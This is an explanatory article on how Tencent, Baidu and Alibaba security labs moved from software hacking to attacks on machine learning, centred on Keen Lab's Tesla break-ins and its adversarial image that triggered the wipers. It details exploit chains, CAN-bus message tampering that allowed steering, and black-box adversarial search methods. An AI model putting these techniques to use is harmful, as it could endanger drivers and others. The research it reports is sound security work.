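# How security labs at Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba moved from hacking to attacks on machine learning

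## The labs and the two kinds of attack

Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba are three of the largest internet companies in China. Tencent runs the messaging service WeChat and a games business, Baidu runs a search engine and develops self-driving cars, and Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud service. Each has security labs that look for flaws in its own and other firms' products and publish some of what they find. The older labs became known for finding flaws in browsers, phones and operating systems, and in the late 2010s several of them also took up machine learning. In the best-known result, from 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab used a generated image to start a Tesla's wipers and marks on the road to lead the car into the opposing lane.

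The first teams' members came from an older hacking scene. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, members of China's early informal hacker groups, the "Honkers", went on to found security start-ups and helped build the security teams at all three companies.

### Keen, from contest team to company lab

Keen Security Lab began outside Tencent, as the research team of a small Shanghai company. In an interview relayed by The Hacker News' *The Keen Team* (2014), co-founder Lv Yiping said that half of the members came from Microsoft and half had studied mathematics. The team became famous through Pwn2Own, a yearly contest in Vancouver with a separate edition for mobile phones. Entrants must break into fully updated browsers, phones and operating systems using previously unreported flaws, so a win is good evidence of skill.

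In 2013 the team broke into an iPhone at the mobile contest in 30 seconds. The next spring in Vancouver, it broke into Apple's Safari browser in 20 seconds and Adobe Flash on Windows 8.1 in 15. These times cover only the final run. Chen Liang, a leading member, had shut himself in a rented house for two months to read code and found a usable flaw only half a month before the contest.

*From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024), an ETH Zurich study of Chinese hacking contests, tracks the prize money Chinese teams won abroad. Keen Team won $115,000 in Vancouver in 2014, about 13% of the total. In 2015 it competed together with staff of Tencent PC Manager, the company's security program for Windows, and won $125,000 for attacks on Adobe Reader, Flash and the Windows font system. The two groups then merged into Tencent Keen Security Lab, which gives January 2016 as its founding date. That year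 one of the lab's teams won the Vancouver contest's overall title, "Master of Pwn". The lab also won the mobile contest, with 45 points and $215,000 according to Zhejiang University (2016), which had two of its own people on the team. In 2017 Chinese entrants together won 79% of the prize money in Vancouver. The Chinese government ended this run in 2018 by barring researchers from such contests abroad.

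All of this was conventional exploitation, which means taking control of a system through flaws in its code or configuration. It required no knowledge of machine learning.

When Tencent Keen Security Lab published its Tesla work, it noted that it belonged to Tencent's Cloud and Smart Industries Group. The lab's founding statement promised that its research results would go into Tencent products, and presented research on connected devices and cars as support for a company strategy with the slogan "Connect Everything". The lab thus planned to study cars for commercial reasons before anyone there had published an attack on a car's vision.

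Keen's founders also ran a contest, GeekPwn, which began in 2014 and concentrated on smart devices. According to the press release *GeekPwn 2016 hackers highlight vulnerabilities of leading smart devices* (PR Newswire, 2016), the guests that year included Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI and already one of the best-known researchers on attacks against machine-learning models. The people around Keen had therefore encountered the subject by the end of 2016, though this did not mean they could carry out such attacks themselves. A year later GeekPwn announced an AI security session. At least two of its suggested tasks used AI to break other things: reading a password from a video of someone's hand movements, and solving CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs.

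### The other labs

Tencent's Blade Team was active by December 2017, when Dou (2017), in *Tencent Security Squad Finds Flaw in Google's AI Platform*, reported that it had found a flaw in TensorFlow, a software library for building and running machine-learning models. Although machine learning was a new subject for a security team, Blade Team had used an old method, finding a mistake in the code of the sort that might let an attacker take over the system. *Bo Zhang*, a speaker's page from the Black Hat security conference, lists the team's fields as connected devices, mobile devices, cloud infrastructure and AI. Zhang, the team's technical leader, also helped to run Tencent's own intrusion-detection system.

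Tencent set up the younger Zhuque Lab in 2019 under its Security Platform Department, according to the lab's own page. The lab says it focuses on AI security, covering language models, AI agents, and the detection of machine-made text and images. That description is recent, and the lab's priorities may have been different in 2019. The lab also says on the same page that it helped NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and the Linux project fix critical flaws, so it has done ordinary software security work despite its stated focus on AI.

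Baidu's X-Lab was presenting attacks on machine vision by 2018. Black Hat's *Tao Wei* places the lab under Baidu USA. Wei, its head, came from software security and had become known at Baidu for mostly defensive work. *Dr. Wei (Lenx) Tao*, in the conference-talk database InfoconDB, credits him with starting MesaLock Linux, a version of the Linux operating system built to avoid memory errors, and the Rust SGX SDK, a kit for writing programs that run in a protected area of the processor. Another X-Lab team, listed in InfoconDB's *Chenfu Bao*, studied phones, connected devices and the core of Linux.

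Baidu's X-Lab is separate from two groups with similar names, Baidu Security Lab's "X-Team" and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The X-Team's head, who has found many browser flaws, moved from work on malicious web addresses and targeted attacks to the security of autonomous driving, according to InfoconDB's *Zheng Huang*. Xuanwu Lab competed at Pwn2Own alongside Keen and uses "xlab" in its web address.

Alibaba's two groups have a different background. Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How Adversarial Attacks Threaten AI* places Turing Lab in the Alibaba Security division. By 2019 the lab was showing its work at an AI research conference. Its products were machine-learning systems, and Youku Technology's *Alibaba Showcases AI Innovations in Entertainment and Security at IJCAI 2019* lists face recognition and Green Net, a service that detects risky content, among them. A lab that runs such filters faces attacks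 from the first day, because people who want to post forbidden content will alter it until the filter lets it through. Turing Lab could therefore start working on adversarial machine learning as a defender, without having hacked phones first.

The Alibaba Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory (AAIG) followed on 13 July 2021. Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory* (2021) reports that it had 120 researchers and a programme ranging from adversarial learning to algorithmic fairness. Synced also describes the lab as "tackling over 200 AI applications", which a Chinese notice from the broker uSMART identifies as places inside and outside Alibaba where Green Net was in use. Green Net had been a Turing Lab product two years earlier, so AAIG probably took over existing work, and its headcount does not show that Alibaba added 120 specialists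 in attacking models. AAIG's few public code repositories include a library for making vision models more robust and code for an attack on models whose workings the attacker cannot see.

### Breaking code and misleading a model

In a simple case of conventional exploitation, a program reserves 16 bytes of memory for a user's name and copies in whatever arrives without checking its length. An attacker sends 40 bytes. The first 16 fill the reserved space and the rest overwrite the memory next to it. That memory may hold the address of the instruction to run once the copying is done. The attacker chooses the extra bytes so that they replace this address with one that leads to code the attacker wants to run. The processor then runs that code, which lets the attacker control what the machine does.

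Modern systems block this simplest version, so attackers often need an exploit chain, which uses several flaws one after another to get from an outside connection to control of a protected component. They can still gain a lot. The Hacker News' *Critical SQLite Flaw Leaves Millions of Apps Vulnerable to Hackers* (December 2018) described "Magellan", a flaw that Blade Team found in SQLite, a database program built into millions of applications. The flaw could let a remote attacker run code, read a program's memory or crash the program.

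An attacker can make a machine-learning model give a wrong output by deliberately altering its input, without changing its code. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that an image classifier labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and added a faint layer of what looks like noise. The picture looked the same to a person, but the classifier now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

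The noise was anything but random. Training a model means adjusting its internal weights so that a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the answer is, goes down. Goodfellow and his co-authors held the weights fixed and adjusted the image so that the loss went up:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y the correct label, θ the model's weights and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising or lowering each colour value in the image makes the answer worse. The formula uses only that direction and changes every value by the same tiny step ε, which was 0.007 in the panda picture.

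Small changes to an image can have a large combined effect because it has so many input values. In a simple linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing every input by ε, each in the direction that pushes the output the same way, shifts the output by ε·m·n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so changes that each contribute almost nothing can together change the label. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argued that large neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to hold.

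The weaknesses behind the two attacks also differ in how they can be repaired. A programmer can fix the memory error above by adding one check on the length of the name. The panda classifier's weakness lies in what the model learned, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Zhong, Jia and colleagues at Baidu's X-Lab called defence hard in the conclusion of *Perception Deception*, their slides for a 2018 talk, and appealed for others to work on it.

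### What the attacker knows

The panda attack is a white-box attack because the attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as is usually the case with a commercial service. The attacker can either send many slightly different inputs and observe how the outputs change, or build an adversarial example on their own model and hope it also fools the target. The tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another is called transferability.

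How easily an adversarial example transfers from one model to another depends on the attacker's goal. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested this on large models and a large set of images. Examples that only had to produce some wrong label transferred easily, but those made with existing methods to produce one particular wrong label almost never produced it on another model. Liu and colleagues made this more likely by building each example against several models at once, and they used such images to fool Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier whose internals they could not see.

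A security lab can also turn a black-box attack into a white-box one by hacking the computer that runs the model. An attacker with root access, meaning full administrative control of a computer, can often copy the model and study it at leisure. This is the most concrete way hacking skills could help with attacks on machine learning, especially against cars and phones, which store their models on the device.

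### From the image file to the street

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker can give the model a file, but a car's model receives whatever the camera sees. A physical-world attack is an adversarial example made of real objects, such as stickers or a display, and seen through a real sensor. According to the X-Lab slides, this is much harder because the panda method changes every pixel, and an attacker can't alter every part of a real scene, such as the sky. The attacker has to confine the change to an area within reach. An adversarial patch is an adversarial example limited to one part of the image, so that it can go on a poster or a screen.

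The patch must then still work when seen through a camera. Its size and shape in the picture change with the camera's distance and angle, and glare and dusk alter its brightness. It may also hang a little to one side of the intended spot. Printers and lenses distort colour, as Zhong and colleagues showed by photographing a printed colour chart with a phone and comparing the result with the digital original. YOLOv3, the object detector they attacked, works on frames of 416 by 416 pixels, so a poster that fills a tenth of the frame's width is only about 42 pixels across, and fine patterns disappear. A change as slight as the one in the panda picture would very probably be lost in these distortions.

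Zhong and colleagues had technical answers to most of these problems. For changing light, their answer was to "get a stable environment", which avoided the problem. They claimed success for white-box attacks with a careful setup, and a demonstration that looks effortless on video may depend on both conditions.

Attacking a machine-learning model takes optimisation, statistics and patient work with cameras, while finding a memory error takes reading machine code and guessing where a programmer was careless. Did skill in breaking software help these labs to break models, or did the firms simply add a separate group of machine-learning researchers under the same name? If the skill carried over, the attacks on models should depend at some step on a break-in, for instance to extract a model or to learn how a car processes its camera images. If the firms added a separate group, the attacks should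 resemble those in academic papers on adversarial examples, with public models as targets and no hacking.

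## Keen Lab's remote break-ins to Tesla cars, 2016 to 2019

Keen first attacked Tesla's cars with the skills it had shown at Pwn2Own. Keen Security Lab's *Car Hacking Research*, published on 19 September 2016, reported that after several months of study the lab could remotely control an unmodified Model S, parked or moving. A car contains many small computers called electronic control units (ECUs), which run parts such as the doors, brakes and steering. They exchange short messages over shared wiring called the CAN bus, and a unit normally acts on a well-formed message without checking who sent it. Anyone who can put messages on that wiring can therefore operate the parts.

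Keen believed that this was the first remote attack on a Tesla to reach the CAN bus. But two Americans had already broken into a Model S through its media system in 2015 and could start and stop the car remotely, according to *Tesla fixes security in Model S after Chinese hack* (2016), a report by the news agency AFP.

Fortune's *Tesla Fixes Security Bugs After Claims of Model S 'White Hat' Hack* (2016) describes the lab's video, in which the researchers braked a moving car, started its wipers and opened its trunk. The Next Web's *Tesla races to issue security update after researchers hack its Model S* (2016) reports that they braked the car from 12 miles away. Tesla called the risk to customers "very low" because the attack worked only while someone was using the car's web browser and the car was close enough to a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot to connect to it. The 12-mile distance is compatible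 with Tesla's account if the hotspot was near the car and the person sending the commands was 12 miles away.

Ten months later Keen remotely hacked Tesla cars again, this time with a Model X as well. In *This Tesla Investor's Tech Team Just Hacked the Model X*, Shen (2017) reported that the team could open the doors and trunk and control the brakes and lights, and that Tencent was by then Tesla's biggest investor after Elon Musk. Charlie Miller, who had hacked a Jeep with Chris Valasek in 2015, told the Black Hat audience that only three groups in the world had hacked cars, and that Keen had done it twice.

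### From the browser to the CAN bus

Keen published the details of each attack about a year later. *FREE-FALL* (Nie, Liu and Du, Black Hat USA 2017) describes the 2016 attack chain, and *OVER-THE-AIR* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, Black Hat USA 2018) describes the 2017 chain. Together, the papers show what Tesla repaired after the first attack and how Keen got past the repairs.

Both chains began in the web browser on the car's central touchscreen. In 2016 the team found a flaw in the browser, then looked for a way to make it open a malicious page without physical access to the car. They did this by imitating the guest Wi-Fi network that Tesla offered at its body shops and charging stations. Many cars had saved this network and joined it automatically, so a fake hotspot with the same name could get them to connect and then redirect the browser. For a car on the mobile network, the team thought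 a phishing link or a mistyped address would be enough, though both depend on a mistake by the person in the car.

The car's browser used an old version of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, which Keen had broken into on stage in 2014. One of the two WebKit flaws in the 2016 chain, with a catalogue number from 2011, was the team's own discovery. Keen's contest experience therefore carried over directly to cars. The work was still hard, because the researchers had no copy of the car's browser program and no way to debug it.

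Tesla fixed both flaws and restricted the browser more tightly, but it kept the old engine. In 2017 Keen Lab needed only one new flaw in that engine to break into the browser again. The browser released a piece of memory while a web page still held a reference to it, so the page could read and change whatever the browser stored there next. Tesla moved to a much newer version of WebKit in early 2018.

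Even with control of the browser, the team was confined by AppArmor, a Linux security feature that limited what the browser could access. To get past it, the team needed a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system. In 2016 it used a well-known flaw, catalogued in 2013, that Tesla had not patched. This gave the team root access to the central display computer. Tesla then patched the well-known kernel flaws and later moved to a newer kernel with stronger defences.

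For the second attack, Keen therefore had to find an unreported kernel flaw, which Nie and colleagues said took a lot of work. The flaw was in Nvidia's code for managing graphics memory, where a counting error let an attacker lower any number in the kernel's memory by one. The kernel keeps a table with the addresses of its own functions. The team lowered one of these addresses step by step until it pointed to a different piece of existing code, which let them write to the kernel's memory as they liked.

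The next obstacle was the gateway, a separate ECU that passes messages between the display computer and the CAN bus. In 2016 its maintenance console accepted a fixed password, which the team found in the gateway's own software. The gateway also installed new software after verifying only a checksum, a number calculated from a file's contents to catch copying errors. Anyone who alters a file can calculate a new checksum. Keen installed its own version and could then send any message to the car's parts, even while it was being driven.

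It could also block messages. The trunk normally stays shut at speed because its controller receives the car's speed, so the team blocked that message to get around this. In another test, they switched the stability control unit into its programming mode at low speed. The unit stopped sending messages, and the car lost power assistance for both steering and brakes. Nie and colleagues called this a potential safety issue, which seems like an understatement, since the driver suddenly has to brake and steer with much more force.

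Tesla released an update (7.1, build 2.36.31) within ten days of Keen's report. It introduced code signing, in which the manufacturer signs its software with a secret key and the gateway uses a matching public key to detect any change. Keen judged the cryptography too strong to attack and looked at the code around it. The gateway started update software only from a file with one reserved name, and it blocked renaming a file to that name unless the file had a valid signature. The team asked to rename a file to the reserved name with a space in front. The gateway allowed the change because the two names differed, but its file system then dropped the space, which gave the file the reserved name.

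Once the researchers had got through the gateway, they could rewrite the software of the small ECUs behind it, because those ECUs didn't check signatures. They changed several of them to make the Model X perform their own version of its built-in light and door show. To learn what the numbers in the show's instruction table meant, they tried different values and compared them with video of the car. Xinhua (2017) reported that Keen had told Tesla about the flaws in June, and Tesla fixed them in July with version 8.1 (17.26.0).

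### Into the Autopilot ECU

In the 2017 attack, Keen also used its access to the display computer to gain root access to the Autopilot ECU, the computer that runs Tesla's driver assistance. It kept this step out of its announcement that summer and presented it in 2018. Nie and colleagues believed they were the first to publicly demonstrate a break-in to an Autopilot module.

This ECU offered few ways in. The team used its update installer, which ran with root access and took instructions from the display computer. A newly added command let the sender choose a file for the installer to hand out. The researchers chose one containing a privileged account's password, which let them make the installer run any command.

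The flaw, which the team tested in version 17.17.4, existed for less than a month. Tesla closed it in mid-2017, according to the slides for Keen Security Lab's talk *How we Remotely Compromised the Gateway, BCM, and Autopilot ECUs of Tesla*. Tesla disabled the new command on the Autopilot ECU and limited which folders the update program could share. It also stopped using access tokens as passwords, tightened the firewall and prevented cars from returning to older software. The attack chain Keen showed in August 2018 had therefore not worked on an updated car for about a year.

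In July 2017 the team told Xinhua that it would next focus on "the safety issue of self-driving modules", though it had probably already gained access to one by then.

Keen Security Lab published the results in March 2019 as *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*. The test car was a Model S 75 with software 2018.6.1, in which the 2017 flaw no longer worked. Keen used a different flaw to gain root access, again through the update program, and Tesla fixed it in version 2018.24. Tesla numbers its releases by year and week, so the fix dates from about mid-2018.

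Keen claimed that it could obtain this root access remotely, but the evidence for that is less complete than for the earlier attacks. The script it published for version 2018.6.1 starts from inside the car's network. To explain how an attacker would reach that network from outside, Keen cited the 2017 attack chain, which Tesla had already blocked. Tesla said in a statement, which Keen published, that it had fixed the main vulnerability in 2017 and again in 2018, both times before Keen reported this research.

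### How a camera image becomes a command

The firmware of the Autopilot ECU had no encryption, so with a copy of it the team could study the programs at leisure. They worked out the path from the camera to the steering:

camera → "vision" program → "cantx" process → LB coprocessor → CAN bus → power steering

The ECU in the test car was a customised Nvidia board with two main processors. All the cameras and the graphics chip that ran the neural networks were attached to one of them, so Keen concluded that this processor did the main processing. Three cameras face forward through the windshield: a main camera, a narrow one for distance and a fisheye with a 120-degree view.

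The "vision" program collected the images from all the cameras. Raw images didn't suit the neural networks, so the program trimmed a few lines of pixels and compressed the range between the brightest and darkest parts. It then passed each image to a network that depended on the camera. The team was surprised to find that one large network handled most of the tasks, including the detection of lanes and other objects. A separate network used the fisheye image to detect water on the windshield. Further code used the results to track cars, map the surroundings and estimate the rain, and a controller determined the car's response.

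The "cantx" process turns these decisions into vehicle commands. It has no direct connection to the steering's wiring, so it wraps each command in a network packet and sends it to a coprocessor that Keen's report calls LB, for "lizard brain". LB unpacks the command and puts it on the right part of the CAN bus, where the power steering unit or another ECU receives it. LB also forwards readings from the radar and other sensors to the main processors.

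### Steering with a gamepad

Root access to the Autopilot ECU did not immediately let Keen steer the car. Each steering message contains the desired angle, a code for the type of control, a checksum and a counter that goes up by one with every message. The counter, a timestamp and a second, redundant bus protect the steering against false messages. These protections blocked the team's attempt to send forged messages from the Autopilot ECU to LB.

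The researchers changed genuine messages by adding their own code to "cantx" while it was running, at the point where it completes each steering message. The process produced the message as usual, with the correct counter and timestamp, and the added code replaced the angle. The altered message then passed all of LB's checks.

To demonstrate this, the team connected a gamepad to a mobile device by Bluetooth. The device translated the gamepad's movements into steering commands, and the altered "cantx" regularly fetched them over 3G or Wi-Fi. The ECU also sent the actual steering angle back to the device, which needed it to calculate the next command accurately.

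How far the control went depended on the driving mode:

| State of the car | What Keen Security Lab reported |
|---|---|
| Parked | Steering without limits |
| Just shifted from reverse to drive | Steering at a speed of around 8 km/h |
| Adaptive cruise control, at high speed | Steering without limits |
| Driving without adaptive cruise control | Steering possible "by one chance" |

Keen explained the second case by saying that the ECU apparently treated the shift from reverse to drive as automatic parking, during which the ECU is allowed to steer. The third case is the most dangerous because drivers use adaptive cruise control to keep their speed and distance on fast roads. But Keen gave no figure for "high speed" and no number of trials for any of the modes. The phrase "by one chance" could mean a single brief intervention or an occasional success. In its post, Keen stated more confidently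 that the gamepad worked even when the driver had not activated Autopilot. That is also true of the first two cases, so the post does not establish what happens in ordinary driving at speed.

The gamepad demonstration did not attack machine learning. Even if the cameras and neural networks detected the road perfectly, "cantx" could send out a different steering angle. An attacker with this much control does not need to fool a neural network, so root access mattered to Keen's later experiments for another reason.

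### Root access as a research instrument

Someone who wants to mislead a car's neural network from outside can put an object in front of the camera and see what the car does. This is slow and gives little information. If the wipers stay still, the experimenter can't tell whether the object came close to starting them or had no effect.

With root access, Keen could do the experiment inside the computer. The team intercepted the camera image just before it reached the network, replaced it with one of their own and read the network's output. For the wipers, the output was a score between 0 and 1, which the team could compare with the threshold for starting them. Two images that both left the wipers still might score 0.02 and 0.20, so the researchers would know to develop the second one further. Keen used the same method with the lane markings.

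Keen Security Lab had root access but still treated the whole network as a black box, because Tesla had converted its calculations from 32-bit decimal numbers to 8-bit whole numbers to make it faster, and had compiled some layers of its own design into code for the graphics chip. The weights were presumably somewhere on the computer, so a team with more time might have reconstructed the model and calculated gradients for a white-box attack. Keen could still get a precise number for every input, with no company to notice or limit its queries.

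Testing an image took at least a second, because the team had to upload it to the car and wait for the result. This made some obvious methods too slow, such as changing each pixel in turn to see whether the score rises. A camera image has 1,280 by 960 pixels, so one pass would take at least two weeks.

*Too Good to Be Safe*, a 2021 paper by Jing, Tang and colleagues on the same car model and software version, shows how much reverse engineering this kind of access required for lane detection. The "vision" program contained no label marking where it kept the images. The team knew the camera's resolution but not how many bits it used for each pixel, so they calculated the image size for every possibility from 1 to 32 bits. They then recorded each data transfer to the graphics chip while the program ran. Only one of the 32 sizes appeared among the transfers, 2,457,600 bytes, which meant 16 bits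 per pixel.

To find the network's output, the researchers used a file on the car that described the network's layers. It listed the lane result as a grid of 640 by 416 values of 32 bits each, or 1,064,960 bytes. The program reserved memory on the graphics chip in 77 places, and the team looked for the one that reserved exactly this amount. They then knew where the result would be stored, but not when it would be ready. The program started calculations on the chip in 75 places, so they saved the contents of that memory after each calculation, displayed the data as images and looked for the one that showed a lane.

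These steps required skill in taking apart unfamiliar programs, which no knowledge of machine learning could have replaced. Sen Nie and Yuefeng Du, who had written up both Tesla break-ins, also co-wrote this paper. Its first author, Pengfei Jing, belonged to both Keen and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, and other co-authors came from universities. By 2021 at the latest, Keen's hackers were working with academic researchers.

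The team needed root access only on its own car. Keen stressed that the wiper and lane attacks did not require breaking into the target vehicle. Jing and colleagues assumed an attacker who owns a car with the same lane detection as the victim's. Such an attacker can use that car to develop an image or a pattern of stickers, then use it against other cars.

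## The wiper experiment: an image that the car took for rain

Most cars with automatic wipers detect rain with an optical sensor. Light reflects off the windshield onto the sensor, and raindrops on the glass reduce the amount that reaches it. The wipers start when that amount falls below a certain level. Tesla's cars had no such sensor and, from software update 2017.50.3 on, used a camera image to estimate whether the windshield was wet. Keen Security Lab started with this function when it turned from breaking into the Autopilot computer to misleading its neural networks.

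### How the automatic wipers worked

The fisheye camera's network, the "rain classifier", produced a score between 0 and 1 for the probability of water on the glass, which Keen called the "rainy score". One version of the network produced five numbers instead of one, and Tesla's code converted between the two. Keen did not look closely into how the two forms were related.

A controller then chose one of several wiper speeds based on the score, the driver's sensitivity setting and some other conditions. The result went to "cantx", the same process that sent the steering commands, and from there over the CAN bus to the wiper motor.

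Keen gave 0.25 as an example threshold for starting the wipers. The controller also used other conditions, so a score above 0.25 did not guarantee that the wipers would move. The team therefore had to test its images with the wipers switched on as well as read the score.

The wipers were a good place to start because their software only had to take in one image, compare one score with a threshold and send one command. Steering also depends on objects that the software has tracked over time and on a map of the surroundings, so if an altered image does not change the steering, the cause may lie in any of these later stages. With the wipers, the team could attribute a change in the score to the change in the image.

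### Why the known attacks were too slow

Even with root access, Keen could not calculate a gradient, because the network's layers were compiled and it used 8-bit arithmetic. Calculating a gradient means working backwards from the output through every layer, which requires knowing what each layer does. When a network rounds its intermediate results as coarsely as Tesla's did, a tiny change to a pixel often leaves the output unchanged, so there may be no slope to measure.

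The team first tried attacks that other researchers had developed for black-box models. One was ZOO, short for "zeroth order optimization", which estimates the gradient from the outputs alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raised one value in the image by a very small amount, lowered it by the same amount, and compared the two results:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here x is the image, f is a number calculated from the model's output, eᵢ picks out the value to change and h is the size of the change. The result ĝᵢ approximates the gradient for that value. Each value therefore requires two queries.

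A complete estimate for the 1,228,800 pixels of Keen's camera image would take 2,457,600 queries. At one second per query, the fastest the car allowed, that is about 28 days, and an attack may need hundreds of such estimates.

This calculation only illustrates the problem, since ZOO does not estimate the whole gradient. Chen and colleagues thought that would take too much computation, even with a model that answered within tens of milliseconds. Instead, they estimated the gradient for 128 values at a time and changed only those. They also shrank the search by working out a coarse grid of noise, 32 by 32 points in three colours, and enlarging it to the size of the image. Against a large image classifier, they allowed 1,500 steps per image, which comes to 384,000 queries. This took about 20 minutes on their graphics card and succeeded with 88.9% of 150 images. On Keen's car, the same number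 of queries would have taken almost four and a half days for one image. A team could have waited that long once, but hardly every time it wanted to try a different picture or setting.

Keen also tried to build a substitute model. In this method, the attacker sends many images to the target, trains a new network to give the same answers, and then runs a white-box attack on the copy. Every training image would again have had to go through the car. Transferability was also a problem, because an image that fools the copy may not fool the target. When Chen and colleagues tested substitutes on a standard set of tiny pictures, the best attack produced a chosen wrong label 11.5% of the time, compared with 97% for ZOO. They thought substitutes could hardly be used against large networks.

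The team tried to speed up existing methods by taking larger steps, but the results were not good enough. It needed a method that worked with far fewer queries.

### Searching with a swarm

Keen chose particle swarm optimisation, a method that James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart based on the way flocks of birds search for food. It keeps a group of candidate solutions, called particles, and moves each one towards the best solutions found so far. It needs only a score for each candidate, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the target works internally.

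In the wiper experiment, each particle was a layer of noise with one value for every pixel of the camera image. The team generated 50 particles at random, added each one to the original image, uploaded the result and recorded the rainy score. The software stored the best version of each particle and the best version overall. It then moved all 50 particles and tested them again.

The later lane paper by Jing and colleagues gives the rule for these moves in its usual form:

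v′ = w·v + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

x′ = x + v′

For one pixel, x is the particle's current noise value and v is its last change, called the velocity. p is the value at that pixel in the particle's own best version, and g is the value in the whole swarm's best version. The constants w, c₁ and c₂ set the weight of each part, while r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1 that keep the particles from all moving the same way.

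Suppose a particle has a noise value of 200 at some pixel, and its last change there was +50. Its own best version had 300 at that pixel, and the best in the swarm had 500. Jing and colleagues used w = 0.3 and c₁ = c₂ = 1. If both random numbers happen to be 0.5, the new velocity is 0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 300 = 215, and the noise value rises to 415. The same calculation changes every other pixel before the particle needs another query.

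One round with 50 particles took about 50 seconds on the car, so the team could have run about 49,000 rounds in the 28 days needed for one full gradient estimate. The swarm does not measure what each pixel contributes, and it may miss the best possible noise. That hardly mattered for this attack, which needed only a score comfortably above the threshold.

Half a year after Keen's report, Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019) at the Rochester Institute of Technology independently tested the same idea. In *They Might NOT Be Giants*, they attacked the type of large classifier that Chen and colleagues had used. Their swarm succeeded with 82% of images after an average of 2,833 queries, which would take 47 minutes at one query per second. They gave ZOO's query count as 1,280,000, over three times what Chen and colleagues' own settings imply, but the swarm used less than a hundredth of even the lower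 number. However, its noise was stronger, leaving images about three times as far from the originals by the usual measure.

Mosli and colleagues also tested different swarm sizes on 100 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. With ten particles, the attack succeeded in 63% of cases, with an average of 215 queries. With 50 particles, the number Keen had used, the success rate rose to 90% and the average to 912 queries. These results make it plausible that Keen could find a working image in an acceptable time, though such small pictures are much easier to search than a full camera frame.

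In Keen's published example, altering an image of a dry scene raised its rainy score from 0.0113 to 0.8204, more than three times the example threshold. The lab wrote that people could hardly tell the two images apart. When the team uploaded the altered image with the automatic wipers on, the wipers "started working very fast".

This is strong evidence that the network could give a badly wrong score for an image that still looked dry, but weaker evidence of how easily this happened. Keen showed one image, said only that the score rose after "several iterations", and did not report how often the search failed. It also did not give the score for random noise of the same strength, so it is hard to know how much the swarm contributed. If ordinary noise had already raised the score to 0.2, the network would have been unreliable with any poor image, and the search would have added little. Keen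 limited the noise values to less than 1,000 in 16-bit numbers but did not say how much of the 16-bit range the image used, so this limit does not show how faint the noise was.

### From the image file to a television

The successful noise covered the whole image, so it could not be used in a physical-world attack. Keen therefore ran the search again with the noise confined to a patch. The score was lower but still above the threshold.

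The team could not easily turn even this patch into a real object, because its shape and brightness were hard to reproduce in front of the car. Adding a limit on how many points could change did not work well either.

The task was also harder than the attacks on road signs and faces that other researchers had demonstrated. A sticker on a stop sign has to affect only the part of the image containing the sign. Water can appear anywhere on a windshield, so the rain classifier used the whole picture. A patch in one corner had to raise the rain score while the rest of the image still showed a dry windshield.

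Keen then stopped trying to copy its digital noise into the real world and instead ran the search through the car's own camera, with an electronic display placed in front of the car. It called this method "end to end adversarial example generation". The display showed a pattern, the fisheye camera recorded it, the network produced a score, and the search program used that score to choose the next pattern.

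In this set-up, every score already reflected how the screen and lens distorted the pattern, so the team did not need a colour chart like X-Lab's to predict the distortion. Patterns that looked good on the screen but came out badly in the camera image scored low and dropped out. The team still needed root access to the test car to read the scores.

Keen still had to choose what kind of pattern to show. It began with salt-and-pepper noise, which is scattered black and white pixels, and also tried a coloured version. Neither raised the score much. The team suspected that the camera's resolution was too low. When several pixels of a display fall on one pixel of the camera, black and white dots blend into grey, and the pattern is lost. The fisheye lens made this worse because it made the display much smaller in the image.

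Keen succeeded with Worley noise, a computer graphics method for generating textures such as stone, water or living cells. The program scatters points at random and sets each pixel's brightness by its distance from the nearest point. This produces rounded cells much larger than a pixel, so the camera can still record them when the display looks small. The pattern is also easier to search. With 100 points, for example, the search has to choose only 200 coordinates, compared with more than a million separate pixel values for the digital attack. Keen did not say how many points it used or which of the pattern's settings the search changed.

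According to Keen Security Lab, showing this picture on a television had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windshield. The lab suggested that Worley noise worked because the network reacted mainly to texture. That is plausible, but it makes the television test a different kind of result from the digital one, in which an image that looked dry to a person got a high score. On the television, the network responded to a texture that people also use to imitate water. Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked* described the test simply as showing images of water to the camera.

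The television picture is still an adversarial example, because the team designed it to produce a wrong output and the windshield was dry. But a photograph of real raindrops on the same screen might also have started the wipers, without any search for an adversarial image. Keen did not report such a comparison, nor did it report the score the television picture reached, the number of attempts, or the size, distance and brightness of the display. The test therefore shows that a picture on a screen can start the wipers, but not how reliably this works or how much the picture has to be optimised.

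### Tesla's reply and the taxi screen

Keen Security Lab published Tesla's response with its results. Tesla objected that the television had stood directly in front of the windshield, which it said "is not a real-world situation that drivers would face". The company did not consider this a safety or security issue. It added that its owners' manual described the automatic wiper setting as being in beta, and that drivers could switch to manual at any time.

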